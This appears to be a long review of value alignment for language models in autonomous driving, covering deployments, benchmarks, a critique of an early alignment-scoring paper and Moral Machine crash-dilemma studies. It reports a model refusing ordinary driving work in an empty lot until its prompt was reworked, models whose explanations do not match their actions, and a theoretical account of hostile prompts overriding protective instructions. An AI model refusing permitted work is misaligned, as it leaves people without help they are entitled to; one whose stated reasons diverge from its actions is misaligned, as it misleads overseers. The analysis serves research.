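# Aligning Language Models That Make or Explain Driving Decisions with Social Values and Traffic Norms

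## Language models in self-driving cars and what aligning them means

In a self-driving car, software steers, accelerates and brakes for some or all of a journey. Since 2023, researchers and manufacturers have been adding language models to that software. A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text that produces text in response to a prompt. A vision-language model also takes images as input. Developers hope these models will give the software general knowledge, for instance that a pedestrian with a white cane may not see the car coming.

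When a language model influences how a car moves, it matters whether its decisions suit the people around the car. Researchers use the term "value alignment" for the degree to which a system's decisions fit a stated set of human values. On the road, those values are often traffic norms, which are shared expectations about conduct, set by law or custom. Most of the evidence so far comes from models answering text prompts, simulation and recorded drives, with very little from cars on public roads.

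### From camera to brake

Suppose a car is travelling at 40 kilometres an hour towards a marked crossing without traffic lights. A woman stands on the kerb about a metre from the stripes, looking at her phone. The car is 40 metres away and will reach her in roughly three and a half seconds. Another car follows close behind, and the passenger in the first car is late for a train.

A conventional driving system deals with this in four steps. Perception software turns camera images and laser or radar returns into a list of objects, in this case one pedestrian standing still beside a crossing. Prediction software estimates what each object will do next, and might give the woman a 30 per cent chance of stepping out within three seconds. The planner then chooses the car's next manoeuvre, such as slowing down to yield, and computes a trajectory, which is the car's sequence of future positions. Control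 software finds the brake pressure and steering angle that keep the car on that trajectory. The system repeats these steps several times a second.

Engineers usually build these parts separately and write many of the rules connecting them by hand. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in their survey, *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, that such designs handle unusual scenes poorly and that early errors carry over into later parts. If the perception software mistakes the woman for a signpost, the prediction software predicts that she won't move, and the planner keeps the car at the same speed based on that prediction.

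Some developers therefore replaced the whole line with a single network that maps camera images straight to motion. That removed the handwritten joints, but it left a network whose workings nobody could easily inspect, that did poorly in situations rare in its training data, and that could not follow a spoken instruction. Language models entered driving largely as a remedy for those faults. A vision-language-action model is a vision-language model extended to output vehicle motion, usually a path for the next few seconds, often with a written reason. Hu and colleagues write its general form as

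$$a_t = H(F(x \mid \theta))$$

$x$ stands for all inputs at time $t$, which include camera images, the car's speed, an instruction such as "turn left at the next intersection", and perhaps laser measurements. The vision-language model $F$, with learned parameters $\theta$, combines these inputs into one internal representation. The action head $H$ converts that representation into the action $a_t$. The action can be a phrase, a list of points on the road, a profile of speed and curvature over time, or direct values for steering, throttle and brake. If it is a list of points at equal time intervals, the points get closer together before the stripes as the car brakes for the woman.

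### Where a language model can enter

A language model need not do the whole job. It can take on any of several roles, and the crossing looks different from each.

| Role | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a manoeuvre | Images, or a written description of the woman, the crossing and the car's speed | "Slow down and prepare to yield" |
| Producing a trajectory | Images, the car's recent motion, the navigation instruction | Points for the next few seconds, ending short of the stripes |
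| Explaining a decision | The scene and the car's action | "Slowing because a pedestrian may cross" |
| Talking with the passenger | "I'm late, can you hurry?" | A reply, and perhaps a changed setting in the planner |
| Translating rules offline | The passage of the traffic code on crossings | A condition that software can check, such as a top speed when someone is waiting |

When the language model only chooses a manoeuvre, an ordinary planner computes the trajectory. Hu and colleagues call this a dual-system design because it pairs slow deliberation with fast execution. One advantage is that the planner can enforce physical and safety limits on whatever the language model proposes. *Large Language Models for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (Li, Katsumata and colleagues, 2024) lists a simple early system from 2023, in which GPT-3.5 picked among ready-made controllers according to a stated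 intention, and a more ambitious one from 2024, in which GPT-4 took in images, sensor data, regulations and weather and output braking and throttle commands. A one-word manoeuvre is easy to check against a rule, but "yield" leaves open how early and how hard the car brakes, which is most of what a pedestrian at the kerb can see.

One model can also fill several roles. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super outputs a trajectory with reasons, names manoeuvres such as yield or stop, answers questions about a scene, and can label recorded clips offline. In this field, an explainer is a model, or part of one, that puts the reasons for the car's actions into words. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the action, but a reader cannot tell from the words alone whether it is faithful or only sounds plausible. For example, the explanation "Slowing because a pedestrian may cross" would read the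 same if the network had reacted to the brake lights of a car further ahead.

Talking with the passenger is sometimes a language model's least consequential role, but it can also change how the car drives. *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) describes a system called Talk2Drive that turns spoken requests into parameters for an existing driving system. Cui, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested language models that take passengers' instructions, both in simulation and in a real vehicle. In a car built this way, "can you hurry?" could shorten the distance at which the car begins to slow for the woman, even though the passenger didn't mention her.

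When a language model translates the traffic code offline, it can take minutes over a clause, and an engineer can review the result before any car uses it. But if a mistranslation gets through, cars will repeat the error wherever that clause applies.

### What is on the road at the end of 2026

Waymo, the American robotaxi company, has put Google's Gemini into its purpose-built Ojai vehicles, where it adjusts the air conditioning, recommends coffee shops and gives information about the journey. It is the language model that robotaxi riders are most likely to meet, and it has no part in driving. *Waymo adds Gemini for all riders and reveals custom 5nm chip* (Alvarez, 2026) reported that every Ojai rider could use it by late August. According to Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026), the assistant runs independently of the company's driving software, the Waymo Driver. A rider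 can ask it to request a pull-over, but it otherwise controls neither movement nor route, and it has no access to real-time driving data. Without that data it cannot explain the car's driving, so if the passenger asked why the car was slowing at the crossing, any specific answer would be a guess.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large driving model with a component called the Driving VLM, which Waymo trained using Gemini and then tuned on its own driving data. The component interprets rare scenes. If a vehicle is burning on the road ahead, for example, the lanes may be physically clear, but the component can contribute a signal that prompts the car to turn around or take another route. The large model is too big to run on board, so Waymo distils it by training smaller models to reproduce its behaviour. A separate layer of software checks each trajectory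 that the onboard model proposes. Waymo's cars had by then driven well over 100 million miles without a human driver, so a system derived partly from a language model does have some influence on public roads. Waymo does not report how often the Driving VLM changes what a car does, and cites it for rare scenes rather than everyday ones like a pedestrian on a kerb.

NVIDIA's Alpamayo models give language a more central role. These vision-language-action models, whose weights developers can download, produce a written chain of causes along with a trajectory. NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, written before the newest model, describes them as cloud-side teachers, "not in-vehicle runtimes". Their size is the obstacle to running them in a car. The early models have 10 billion parameters and Alpamayo 2 Super has 32 billion, and NVIDIA intends developers to distil the larger model into one small enough to run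 there.

In October 2026 NVIDIA announced Alpamayo 2 Edge, a 2-billion-parameter model small enough to run on board and designed to run ten times a second, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达GTC柏林扩大欧洲自动驾驶合作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's Berlin conference. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) explains that the model writes out its reasoning only when needed, because every word takes computing time. A machine-written summary at the head of that post puts the delay from camera image to trajectory at 160 to 190 milliseconds, during which a car travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers about two metres. That distance hardly matters while the woman is standing still 40 metres away, but it matters a good deal if she steps out when the car is ten metres from her. Writing out less reasoning also makes oversight harder, since a crossing that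 the model handles as routine may leave no stated reason for anyone to examine.

*Lucid's 25,000 Bolt robotaxis will run on Nvidia's self-driving software* (Lambert, 2026) reported on 21 October the largest announced plan for this technology in Europe. The ride-hailing company Bolt has chosen NVIDIA's Alpamayo Stack for at least 25,000 robotaxis from the carmaker Lucid. The stack combines what NVIDIA calls "reasoning AI" with classical perception and planning, so a language model would not drive the cars alone. The first cars are due to start collecting data in Madrid in 2027, initially without riders, subject to regulatory approval. The deal between Bolt and Lucid is a memorandum of understanding with no date for orders, and Lucid expects its first autonomous cars in 2028 at the earliest, according to *Lucid押注自动驾驶“翻身* (2026) from the Chinese financial news agency 财联社. In the United States,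 NVIDIA (2026) plans to launch robotaxis with Uber in Los Angeles and San Francisco in the first half of 2027.

Good driving may not need language at all. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) presents a camera-only driving network with 68 million parameters that trains in under a day on a single eight-processor machine. In AlpaSim, NVIDIA's own driving simulator, the network outscored Alpamayo 1 and 1.5, which are well over a hundred times its size. The comparison leaves out the newer Alpamayo 2 models, and a simulator score doesn't measure how considerately a car behaves at a crossing. Still, the result shifts the case for language models from routine driving skill to things a small network cannot offer: good judgment in rare situations, following instructions, giving reasons that people can read, and perhaps acting on values that people have written down.

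### Five things a car could be aligned with

Calling a driving model aligned means little unless we specify whose values it should match and how the match was measured. There are at least five possible standards: the law, road custom, public preferences, expert judgement, and the passenger's wishes. At the crossing, these quickly lead to different decisions. The details below are hypothetical but ordinary.

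If the local traffic code requires drivers to stop only for people already on the crossing, the car may lawfully continue at 40. If the code also covers people about to step out, the lawful action depends on the woman's intention, so it matters that she is looking at her phone. Developers can test a model's knowledge of such rules with exam questions. *Passing the Driving Knowledge Test* (Wei, Liu and Ohn-Bar, 2025) introduces DriveQA, a benchmark of text and image questions about traffic regulations, signs and right of way.

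Custom may be stricter or looser than the code. In a town where drivers stop for anyone near the kerb, the woman will walk out expecting this car to stop. If nobody in town stops, the driver behind will be unprepared when this car does. Recorded drives are the natural evidence for custom, but they will also contain speeding and tailgating, which a model can learn just as well.

Public preferences are people's answers when asked what a car should do. The best-known attempt to collect such answers is the Moral Machine, an online experiment on imaginary crash dilemmas. At the crossing, a majority might well want every automated car to stop for every waiting pedestrian, including many people who don't stop when they drive themselves. A road-safety engineer might object to that too, because an unexpected full stop risks causing a collision when another car is close behind. The engineer might prefer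 the car to slow down early to a speed from which it could still stop if the woman moved. This passenger wants to catch a train, but a nervous passenger would want the car to stop.

So in the same situation, the car should hold its speed, stop, or slow gently, depending on the target. If the woman steps off the kerb, it should brake under all five targets. A high score on a test made up of such easy scenes therefore gives an evaluator almost no evidence of which target a model fits.

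Published work often treats different alignment targets as one. *DriveAction* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the carmaker Li Auto, contains 16,185 question-and-answer pairs from 2,610 driving scenarios and is meant to match "human preferences". Drivers of automated cars collected the data for these scenarios, so the people who selected the material were inside the vehicle, while the woman is outside it. Li and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback could align driving with both human driving preferences and safety standards, treating the two as if they went together.

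The mathematics of such training shows where the question of whose values gets lost. In the standard model, which Li and colleagues set out, a person who labels examples picks option $l$ from a set of alternatives with probability

$$P(l) = \frac{\exp(\beta U(l))}{\sum_{l'} \exp(\beta U(l'))}$$

where $U$ is the value of an option to that person and $\beta$ measures how consistently the person chooses the better one. Take two options, yield and proceed, and set $\beta$ to 1. Half the labellers are habitual pedestrians who value yielding 2 units above proceeding; the other half are hurried passengers with the opposite view. The formula has the pedestrians choosing "yield" 88 per cent of the time and the passengers 12 per cent. Pool the labels and the split is exactly even, so a model fitted to them with a single $U$ learns that yielding and proceeding are equally good. Not one labeller holds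 that opinion.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, the tester records the model's answer, but the answer does not change what happens next. In a closed-loop test, the model's decisions move a real or simulated car, and the scene changes in response. Much of the research on values in driving uses open-loop tests because they are inexpensive, repeatable and safe.

An open-loop version of the crossing might be a written prompt: a pedestrian is standing near a crossing 40 metres ahead, the car is doing 40 kilometres an hour, what should it do? "Slow down and prepare to yield" seems a good answer, but the model can give it without having to pick the woman out of a cluttered street or judge her distance, and the prompt hints that she is what matters. The answer gives no braking point, and the test doesn't show what the model would do a second later if she looked up and waved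 the car on. Replacing the text with recorded video solves only part of this. The woman in a recording crosses at the same moment whatever trajectory the model proposes, so the data can't show whether the car would have frightened her back onto the kerb.

Errors also compound as a car drives. If it brakes slightly late, its next decision starts from a slightly different scene. GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils Alpamayo 2 Super AI model for safer robotaxis* describes AlpaGym, a training system in which every braking and steering choice changes the simulated surroundings, to expose compounding errors that fixed recordings miss. NVIDIA reports that training Alpamayo 2 Edge this way improved its closed-loop driving by 48.9 per cent over the best version without it. The size of that improvement suggests that learning from recordings alone can leave large gaps in a model's driving ability.

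Ramabadran and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on the gap between how language models talk about driving and how they drive. They fitted a real car, a 2022 Toyota Corolla, with an aftermarket driving computer and let four general-purpose vision-language models try to drive it round a 127-metre course of cones in a parking lot, at no more than 3.5 metres a second. The models received camera frames and could set steering, speed and duration, or stop. The car could keep moving while they computed. GPT-6 Astra finished on its second attempt, a little under five minutes after its first command. The researchers note that a sixteen-year-old needs well under a minute. Claude Fable 5.1 got 45 per cent of the way on its third attempt. Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol never passed the first corner.

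After each failed attempt, the researchers asked the model to reflect on what had gone wrong. Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol diagnosed their mistakes accurately and then drove much as before, which shows that a model can describe the right correction and still fail to make it. Someone grading only the reflections would have rated both models highly. The experiment does not measure values, because it used cones in an empty lot, where the models had no one to yield to. The ranking could also easily change, since each model had only one trial.

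The wording of the task also mattered. GPT-6 Astra at first often refused to drive in the empty lot, and the researchers had to reframe the task and rework their prompt before it would drive. Yet in a separate test that Ramabadran and colleagues cite, the same model refused only 2 of 100 harmful instructions to a robot arm. If phrasing can determine whether a model acts, its answer to a single phrasing of the crossing question is weak evidence of what it would do at the crossing.

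Text tests can reveal gaps in a model's knowledge before it is used on the road. If the prompt supplies every relevant fact and the model still gives the wrong rule, it has such a gap. But these tests are only a loose guide to how a model will drive, because a driving network trained to imitate drivers who yielded can yield reliably without being able to state any rule. Closed-loop simulation is also limited, because its results depend on how the pedestrians were programmed. If the simulated pedestrians always wait for a gap, a planner that never yields will get through the crossing with a perfect record.

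## An early attempt to score the alignment of eleven driving systems

*A Superalignment Framework in Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models* (Kong, Braunl and colleagues, 2024) was one of the first papers to score the alignment of driving systems built around language models, though it was mainly about data security. Its starting point was that the language models of the time needed more computing power than a car could supply. A car that relied on one had to send images, its exact location and sometimes personal information to a remote server, then act on the response. The data could leak on the way out, and the response could contain wrong numbers or break local law or custom. Apart from the model provider's built-in safeguards, nothing checked what the car sent or received.

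### A checking layer between car and cloud

Kong and colleagues proposed a layer of further language-model agents between the car and the cloud model. On the way out, the layer drops irrelevant queries and holds back sensitive data. On the way back, it checks the answer before the car acts on it. They state the goal as three conditions on any text $s_i$ that enters the system:

$$C(s_i) \subseteq \tilde{C}, \qquad D(s_i) \to 0, \qquad B(s_i) \to 1$$

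$C$ is the set of commands the model issues, all of which must lie in a safe set $\tilde{C}$. $D$ measures how much sensitive data the model receives, on a scale from 0 to 1. $B$ is a behaviour score, which should approach its maximum of 1.

The condition on commands is the easiest to enforce because ordinary code can check it. The commands are a steering angle between −30 and 30 degrees, a speed of up to 40 kilometres an hour, and extras such as doors, wipers and a wheelchair ramp on buses. A range check would reject a steering angle of 70 degrees. But the safe set $\tilde{C}$, as written, is the same for every scene, so it would let a car approach a crossing at 40 kilometres an hour whether a pedestrian was waiting at the kerb or already crossing. The safe set would have to change with the pedestrian's position to prevent this.

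The data condition is also meant to keep her position from the cloud. The ten kinds of sensitive data that Kong and colleagues track include detected obstacles and the car's current speed, and they rate pedestrian detection as high in both sensitive data and relevance to driving. If the cloud model is to decide whether to yield, $D$ can't go to zero. Models small enough to run on board, such as those NVIDIA announced in 2026, ease that conflict because the data can stay in the car.

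Kong and colleagues justify the behaviour condition by pointing to a model's conversations with passengers. In their overview of tasks, they rate value alignment as very important for in-car conversation, moderately important for pedestrian detection, and not important for lane keeping. So the part of the framework that uses the word "alignment" was, at least in its stated purpose, more about how the model talks than how the car treats people outside it.

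They report no test of whether the layer blocks a dangerous command or a passenger's address. Their experiments concern the prompts of other people's systems.

### The behaviour score and a reversed inequality

The score comes from Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, who call their approach "behavior expectation bounds". Choose a kind of behaviour, such as politeness, and suppose that a function $B$ gives every possible sentence a true score from −1 (very bad) to 1 (very good). A model $\mathbb{P}$ that has received a prompt $s^*$ could produce many different sentences, so its score is the average over them:

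$$B_{\mathbb{P}}(s^*) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathbb{P}(\cdot \mid s^*)}[B(s)]$$

If a model answers the crossing prompt with "slow down and prepare to yield" (scored 0.9) 80 per cent of the time and "keep going, she will wait" (scored −0.7) 20 per cent of the time, its behaviour score for considerate driving is 0.72 − 0.14, or 0.58.

In the formula as Kong and colleagues print it, the term being averaged is $B(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives the model before it receives any scene. The average runs over the model's sentences, but this term is the same for every sentence. Two models with the same instructions would therefore get the same score, even if one yielded and the other drove on. This is probably a notation error, though the printed formula matches their experiment fairly well.

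A more serious slip concerns what it means for a model to be alignable. They call a model "$\gamma$-prompt-alignable", for some $\gamma$ above 0 and up to 1, if for any $\epsilon > 0$ there is a prompt $s^*$ such that

$$B_{\mathbb{P}}(s^*) < \gamma + \epsilon$$

This sets an upper bound on the score, so a model that scores −1 on every prompt passes for every $\gamma$. A model that scores at least 0.6 on every prompt fails when $\gamma = 0.5$. When $\gamma = 1$, every model passes because no score can exceed 1.

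The inequality comes from Wolf and colleagues, who use it to define a "prompt-misalignable" model, with $\gamma$ between −1 and 0. It correctly describes a model that some prompt can make behave badly. Kong and colleagues renamed the property and changed the range of $\gamma$, but did not reverse the inequality. Alignment would need $B_{\mathbb{P}}(s^*) > \gamma - \epsilon$.

Even the corrected definition is weak, since it requires only that one good prompt exist. Wolf and colleagues prove that a model can have both a good prompt and one that makes it behave badly. They treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part, which has a small starting weight $\alpha$. Each sentence of a prompt shifts the weights towards whichever part was more likely to have produced it. If $\alpha$ is one in a thousand and each hostile sentence is about 2.7 times more likely under the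 bad part, the two parts have about equal weight after seven such sentences, and the bad part has over 99 per cent of the weight after twelve. As long as $\alpha$ is above zero and the two parts differ enough, some prompt will bring out the bad behaviour.

Under a further assumption about how similar the two parts are, they show that protective instructions placed before the conversation only raise the number of hostile sentences needed. A driving system's prompt is a set of such instructions, and a passenger who can talk to the model can add to it. A well-written system prompt is therefore weak evidence about a system's behaviour. However, this is a worst-case result about prompts that somebody would have to construct, and it doesn't estimate how often an ordinary passenger would stumble on one.

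Later theoretical work examines how much alignment is attainable on average. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the best possible trade-off between a model's reward and its distance from the original model, and finds that generating several answers and keeping the best one comes close to it. Wolf and colleagues had proved that this method gives no guarantee against a hostile prompt. The two results are compatible, but both assume a correct scoring function, which nobody has for driving.

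### Eleven prompts and a judge

Kong and colleagues collected the system prompts from eleven papers and had GPT-4-turbo, at the time one of OpenAI's strongest models, help rate each prompt from 0 to 100 for how closely the driving habits it described matched those of human drivers. They didn't compute $B$ for any driving system. Beside each rating, they listed a "driving safety" percentage from the system's own paper.

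| System | Alignment rating | Safety figure |
|---|---|---|
| DriveMLM | 92 | 78% |
| SurrealDriver | 85 | 81.4% |
| Agent-Driver | 80 | 99.13% |
| DriveLLM | 75 | 66.6% |
| LanguageMPC | 70 | 80% |
| GPT-Driver | 70 | 95.7% |
| Drive Like a Human | 65 | over 60% |
| DiLu | 60 | 93% |
| WayveDriver | 55 | 83.9% |
| DriveGPT4 | 50 | 87.97% |
| ADriver-I | 45 | 91.3% |

Systems with higher-rated prompts do not generally have higher safety figures. The system with the highest-rated prompt has one of the lowest safety figures, while the system with the lowest-rated prompt has a safety figure of 91.3 per cent. Agent-Driver does well on both measures. Across the ten systems with an exact safety figure, the correlation is about −0.3, which is hard to distinguish from zero with only ten points.

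The table also can't establish that rated alignment is unrelated to safety, because its safety column contains more than one quantity.

### Where the safety figures come from

DriveMLM's 78 per cent is an infraction score of 0.78, which Wang and colleagues (2023) report in *DriveMLM* from closed-loop driving in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. *LangProp* (2024) explains how CARLA's evaluator calculates the score. Each route starts at 1, and every offence multiplies it by a penalty: 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle, 0.70 for running a red light and 0.80 for running a stop sign. A system that hit one pedestrian on every route but otherwise drove perfectly would average 0.50, which would not mean it was 50 per cent safe. Apollo, a conventional rule-based system, scored 0.80 in the same test.

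*A Language Agent for Autonomous Driving* (2023) tested Agent-Driver open-loop. The system planned three seconds ahead from moments in nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, and the researchers then checked whether a car-sized box on the planned path would overlap any other road user's recorded position. The average collision rate was 0.09 per cent under one convention for averaging and counting, and 0.21 per cent under another. Subtracting these from 100 gives 99.91 and 99.79, neither of which matches the 99.13 in the table. Readers need at least the convention beside each rate, as in the 2026 survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, which lists Agent-Driver's two rates separately.

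*ADriver-I* (Jia and colleagues, 2023) compared its model's predicted speed and steering with a human driver's. On private, mainly highway recordings, 86.2 per cent of predicted speeds fell within 0.07 metres per second of the driver's, and 96.4 per cent of steering angles within 0.07 radians, or about four degrees. The mean of those two numbers, 91.3, is almost certainly the source of ADriver-I's safety figure, which uses no collision data. The same calculation gives about 69 on nuScenes. Jia and colleagues attribute the gap partly to highways, where speed and steering vary little, and partly to having far more training data of that kind.

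SurrealDriver's 81.4 per cent looks like a miscopied 81.04. *SurrealDriver* (Jin and colleagues, 2023) reports that adding safety rules, memory and driving guidelines to a stripped-down version of the system cut its collision rate in simulation by 81.04 per cent, from about one collision every 69 metres to about one every 363 metres.

WayveDriver's score of 83.9 per cent matches the 8.39 out of 10 that GPT-3.5 gave the model's written answers about driving scenes. DriveLLM is the only one of the eleven systems with road trials, but Kong and colleagues acknowledge that its paper reports response times instead of collision rates.

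*SimLingo* (2025) reports results on two benchmarks that both use the CARLA simulator, yet warns that their score ranges are "not comparable", because one has short routes, on which high scores are easier to get. Agent-Driver and GPT-Driver are among the few systems in the table that were given the same test. By the stricter convention, GPT-Driver's collision rate was 0.44 per cent, about twice Agent-Driver's. If the safety column were read as a share of safe driving, GPT-Driver would appear about five times as dangerous as Agent-Driver.

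### What the alignment rating measured

GPT-4-turbo scored the systems from their prompts alone, with no record of how they drove. The prompt printed in *GPT-Driver* (2023) tells the model that it is the brain of an autonomous vehicle and asks for a safe three-second path without collisions, but most of the text covers coordinates and output format. It scored 70. DriveMLM's prompt, which includes traffic rules and defines each permitted manoeuvre, scored 92. ADriver-I's prompt, which gives a few recent images with the car's speed and steering and asks for the next values, scored 45. The ratings seem to reward prompts that describe careful driving. But ADriver-I learned how to drive from about 1.4 million pairs of images and actions, so its prompt did not need to describe it.

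*GPT-Driver* tested GPT-3.5 on the planning task both with a few worked examples in the prompt and after further training on human trajectories. The collision rate was 5.30 per cent with examples and 0.44 per cent after training. A judge who read only the task instructions could not have told the two planners apart.

Likeness to human drivers is also a debatable target. It reflects how people usually drive, including their bad habits, whereas the paper's abstract refers to driving regulations and human values.

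Another concern is the use of one language model to grade another, which is cheap and can work reasonably well if the grader has facts to check against. In *Driving with LLMs*, the source of WayveDriver's score, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 a description of each scene along with the answer, and also graded 230 answers by hand. GPT-3.5 and the human graders ranked five sets of answers in the same order, but GPT-3.5 was far more lenient. It gave 3.88 out of 10 to answers shuffled at random among the questions, while people gave them 0.26. In *DriveGPT4*, Xu et al. (2023) found ChatGPT's scores unstable enough that they averaged three runs. Kong and colleagues report one score per prompt and no human ratings for comparison.

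A follow-up test by Kong and colleagues suggests how much the choice of language model can matter. They used two models to check how well each of the eleven prompts could handle 250 questions about nuScenes scenes, such as how many cars are present. With GPT-3.5, GPT-Driver's prompt scored 88.0 per cent and ADriver-I's scored 51.2. With Llama 2, GPT-Driver's scored 48.8 and ADriver-I's scored 93.0. They combined the two sets of results in a weighted average, which hides this reversal.

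Rating how a system drives requires a record of its decisions. Later researchers obtained one by having models choose when to merge or yield, or by checking their decisions against legal texts. Jin and colleagues had already tried a simpler method with SurrealDriver, showing 24 licensed drivers video of its simulated driving and asking how human it looked. The full version scored 50 per cent higher than the stripped-down one, but it still hit something every few hundred metres.

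## Crash dilemmas: do language models choose as people do?

Since 2023, researchers have recorded language models' decisions by describing thousands of crashes to them and asking whom the car should spare. The questions come from a survey that millions of people had already answered. On the biggest questions, most models make the same choices as most people, saving humans before pets and more lives before fewer. But many apply these preferences more rigidly than the public as a whole, and on some other questions they make the opposite choice. All of this evidence is open-loop, from models that read text and pick one of two cases.

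### Forty million decisions

The survey is the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere launched in June 2016. A visitor sees a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. In one dilemma, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. Swerving into a barrier kills the passengers, who are a man, a woman and a boy. The visitor clicks on the outcome they think is better. Each session has 13 dilemmas.

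*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million of these decisions from 233 countries and territories. The site drew most of its dilemmas from about 26 million possible combinations of nine factors: humans or pets, more lives or fewer, young or elderly, crossing legally or illegally, high or low social status, fit or less fit, women or men, pedestrians or passengers, and staying on course or swerving. Visitors cared most about saving humans, more lives and the young. They had a weak preference for saving pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course.

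### From clicks to a distance

The measure behind these rankings is the average marginal component effect. For age, it is the probability that respondents spare a young group minus the probability that they spare an elderly one, averaged over everything else that varies in the dilemmas:

$$\delta_{\text{age}} = P(\text{spared} \mid \text{young}) - P(\text{spared} \mid \text{elderly})$$

Suppose 2,000 people each see a young group and an elderly group, one of which must die. Half of them see the young crossing on green and the elderly on red, and 90 per cent of this half spare the young. The other half see the signals reversed, and 59 per cent spare the young. Overall, the young survive in 74.5 per cent of the dilemmas and the elderly in 25.5 per cent, so the effect of age is 0.745 − 0.255, or 0.49. The same answers give an effect for obeying the signal. The group on green survives 90 per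 cent of the time in the first half and 41 per cent in the second, an average of 65.5 per cent. The group on red survives 34.5 per cent of the time, so the effect is 0.655 − 0.345, or 0.31. These percentages are hypothetical, but 0.49 is the value Awad and colleagues found for age.

An effect of 1 means that respondents always spare the young, and −1 means that they always spare the elderly. Zero can mean that nobody cares about age or that opposite preferences cancel out, as with the pooled labels on yielding.

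To compare a model with people, researchers compute the same nine effects from the model's answers and take the straight-line distance between the two sets:

$$D = \sqrt{\sum_{s=1}^{9} (\delta_{h,s} - \delta_{m,s})^2}$$

Here $\delta_{h,s}$ is the human effect for factor $s$ and $\delta_{m,s}$ is the model's. A perfect match gives a $D$ of 0. A model that misses by 0.3 on all nine factors has the same $D$, 0.9, as one that matches people on eight and misses the ninth by 0.9. $D$ alone therefore doesn't show whether a model's preferences are slightly too strong on every factor or badly wrong on one.

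Choosing by coin flip would give a $D$ of about 1.1, so a model with a higher $D$ is further from the public's answers than random choice is. All nine effects are zero for a coin flip, so its $D$ depends only on the human values. Rounded, these are about 0.6 for species and for number of lives, 0.5 for age, 0.3 for law and for status, 0.2 for fitness, 0.1 for gender and for pedestrians, and close to zero for staying on course.

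### Same direction, less compromise

In *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2023) rewrote the dilemmas as text and gave 50,000 of them to GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2, and 10,000 to GPT-4, which cost more to run. The two GPT models came closest to human preferences. PaLM 2 leaned slightly towards saving fewer people. Llama 2 was almost neutral between humans and pets, and favoured passengers over pedestrians.

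Not every model reliably made a choice. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave a usable answer about 95 per cent of the time, and Llama 2 did so about 80 per cent of the time. Takemoto left out a larger version of Llama 2 because it gave almost no usable answers. Refusing to rank lives is a defensible answer to some of these questions, but this method cannot score it.

Takemoto also asked PaLM 2 to explain some of its odder choices. Its explanation for saving the smaller group was often that fewer people would die, and it gave the same explanation when the groups were equal in size. Either the model had miscounted or the explanation was a stock phrase with little connection to the choice, and in both cases it would not help anyone predict the model's next decision.

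The next study, a preprint titled *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024), covered 52 models and showed the extent of the rigidity. Values of $D$ ranged from 0.6, for a January 2024 version of GPT-4, to 2.0, for two small models in Google's Gemma 2 family. The table lists the six factors for which the preprint gives both a human value and a typical value for the GPT-4 family.

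| Preference | People | GPT-4 family |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | above 0.9 |
| More lives over fewer | 0.6 | above 0.9 |
| Lawful over unlawful | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Women over men | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Fit over less fit | 0.2 | −0.1 |

These six gaps alone produce a $D$ of about 0.8. Only on fitness is GPT-4's preference the opposite of the human one. In the other five, GPT-4 favors the same side as people, but more strongly than people do.

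Takemoto suggests that models make uncompromising choices because training rewards confident predictions and because much of their training text comes from Western sources. A simpler possibility is that the comparison is between a single model and the pooled choices of many people. If 75 of 100 people always save the younger group and 25 always save the elderly, their pooled effect is 0.5, though each person's own effect is either 1 or −1. A model that answers like one of the 75 would score 1 and look extreme. A useful comparison would use the $D$ of individual respondents, but that is hard to get from this survey because a single session of 13 dilemmas is too short to estimate nine effects.

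The crowd explanation doesn't explain why a model would reverse a common human preference, or why two versions of the same product would disagree. Early versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash strongly favoured passengers, with an effect of −0.7, while a later version favoured pedestrians just as strongly, at 0.7. $D$ doubled from 0.8 for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters to 1.6 for Llama 3.1, its successor of the same size. The GPT-4o models were also a little further from people than the older GPT-4. A carmaker could not have relied on tests of one version to predict how the next would choose.

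### What size buys

In the 52-model study, the open models with more than 10 billion parameters had a median $D$ of 0.9, the same as the proprietary ones, while the median for all open models was 1.2. Size seemed to matter more than who had built the model. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested this on 75 configurations, from 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters. A configuration here is a model in one mode, so a model that can reason at length before answering may count twice. Across all of them, distance fell with size $S$ as

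$$D \propto S^{-0.10}$$

Making a model ten times larger multiplies the distance $D$ by $10^{-0.10}$, or 0.79, a fall of about 21 per cent. Halving $D$ requires a size increase of a factor $k$ where $k^{-0.10} = 0.5$, so $k = 2^{10}$, or 1,024. The exponent has a standard error of 0.01, and a change of that size has a large effect on the factor, which would be about 2,200 at an exponent of 0.09 and about 550 at 0.11. Even at 0.11, halving the $D$ of a model with a trillion parameters would take a model with about 550 trillion.

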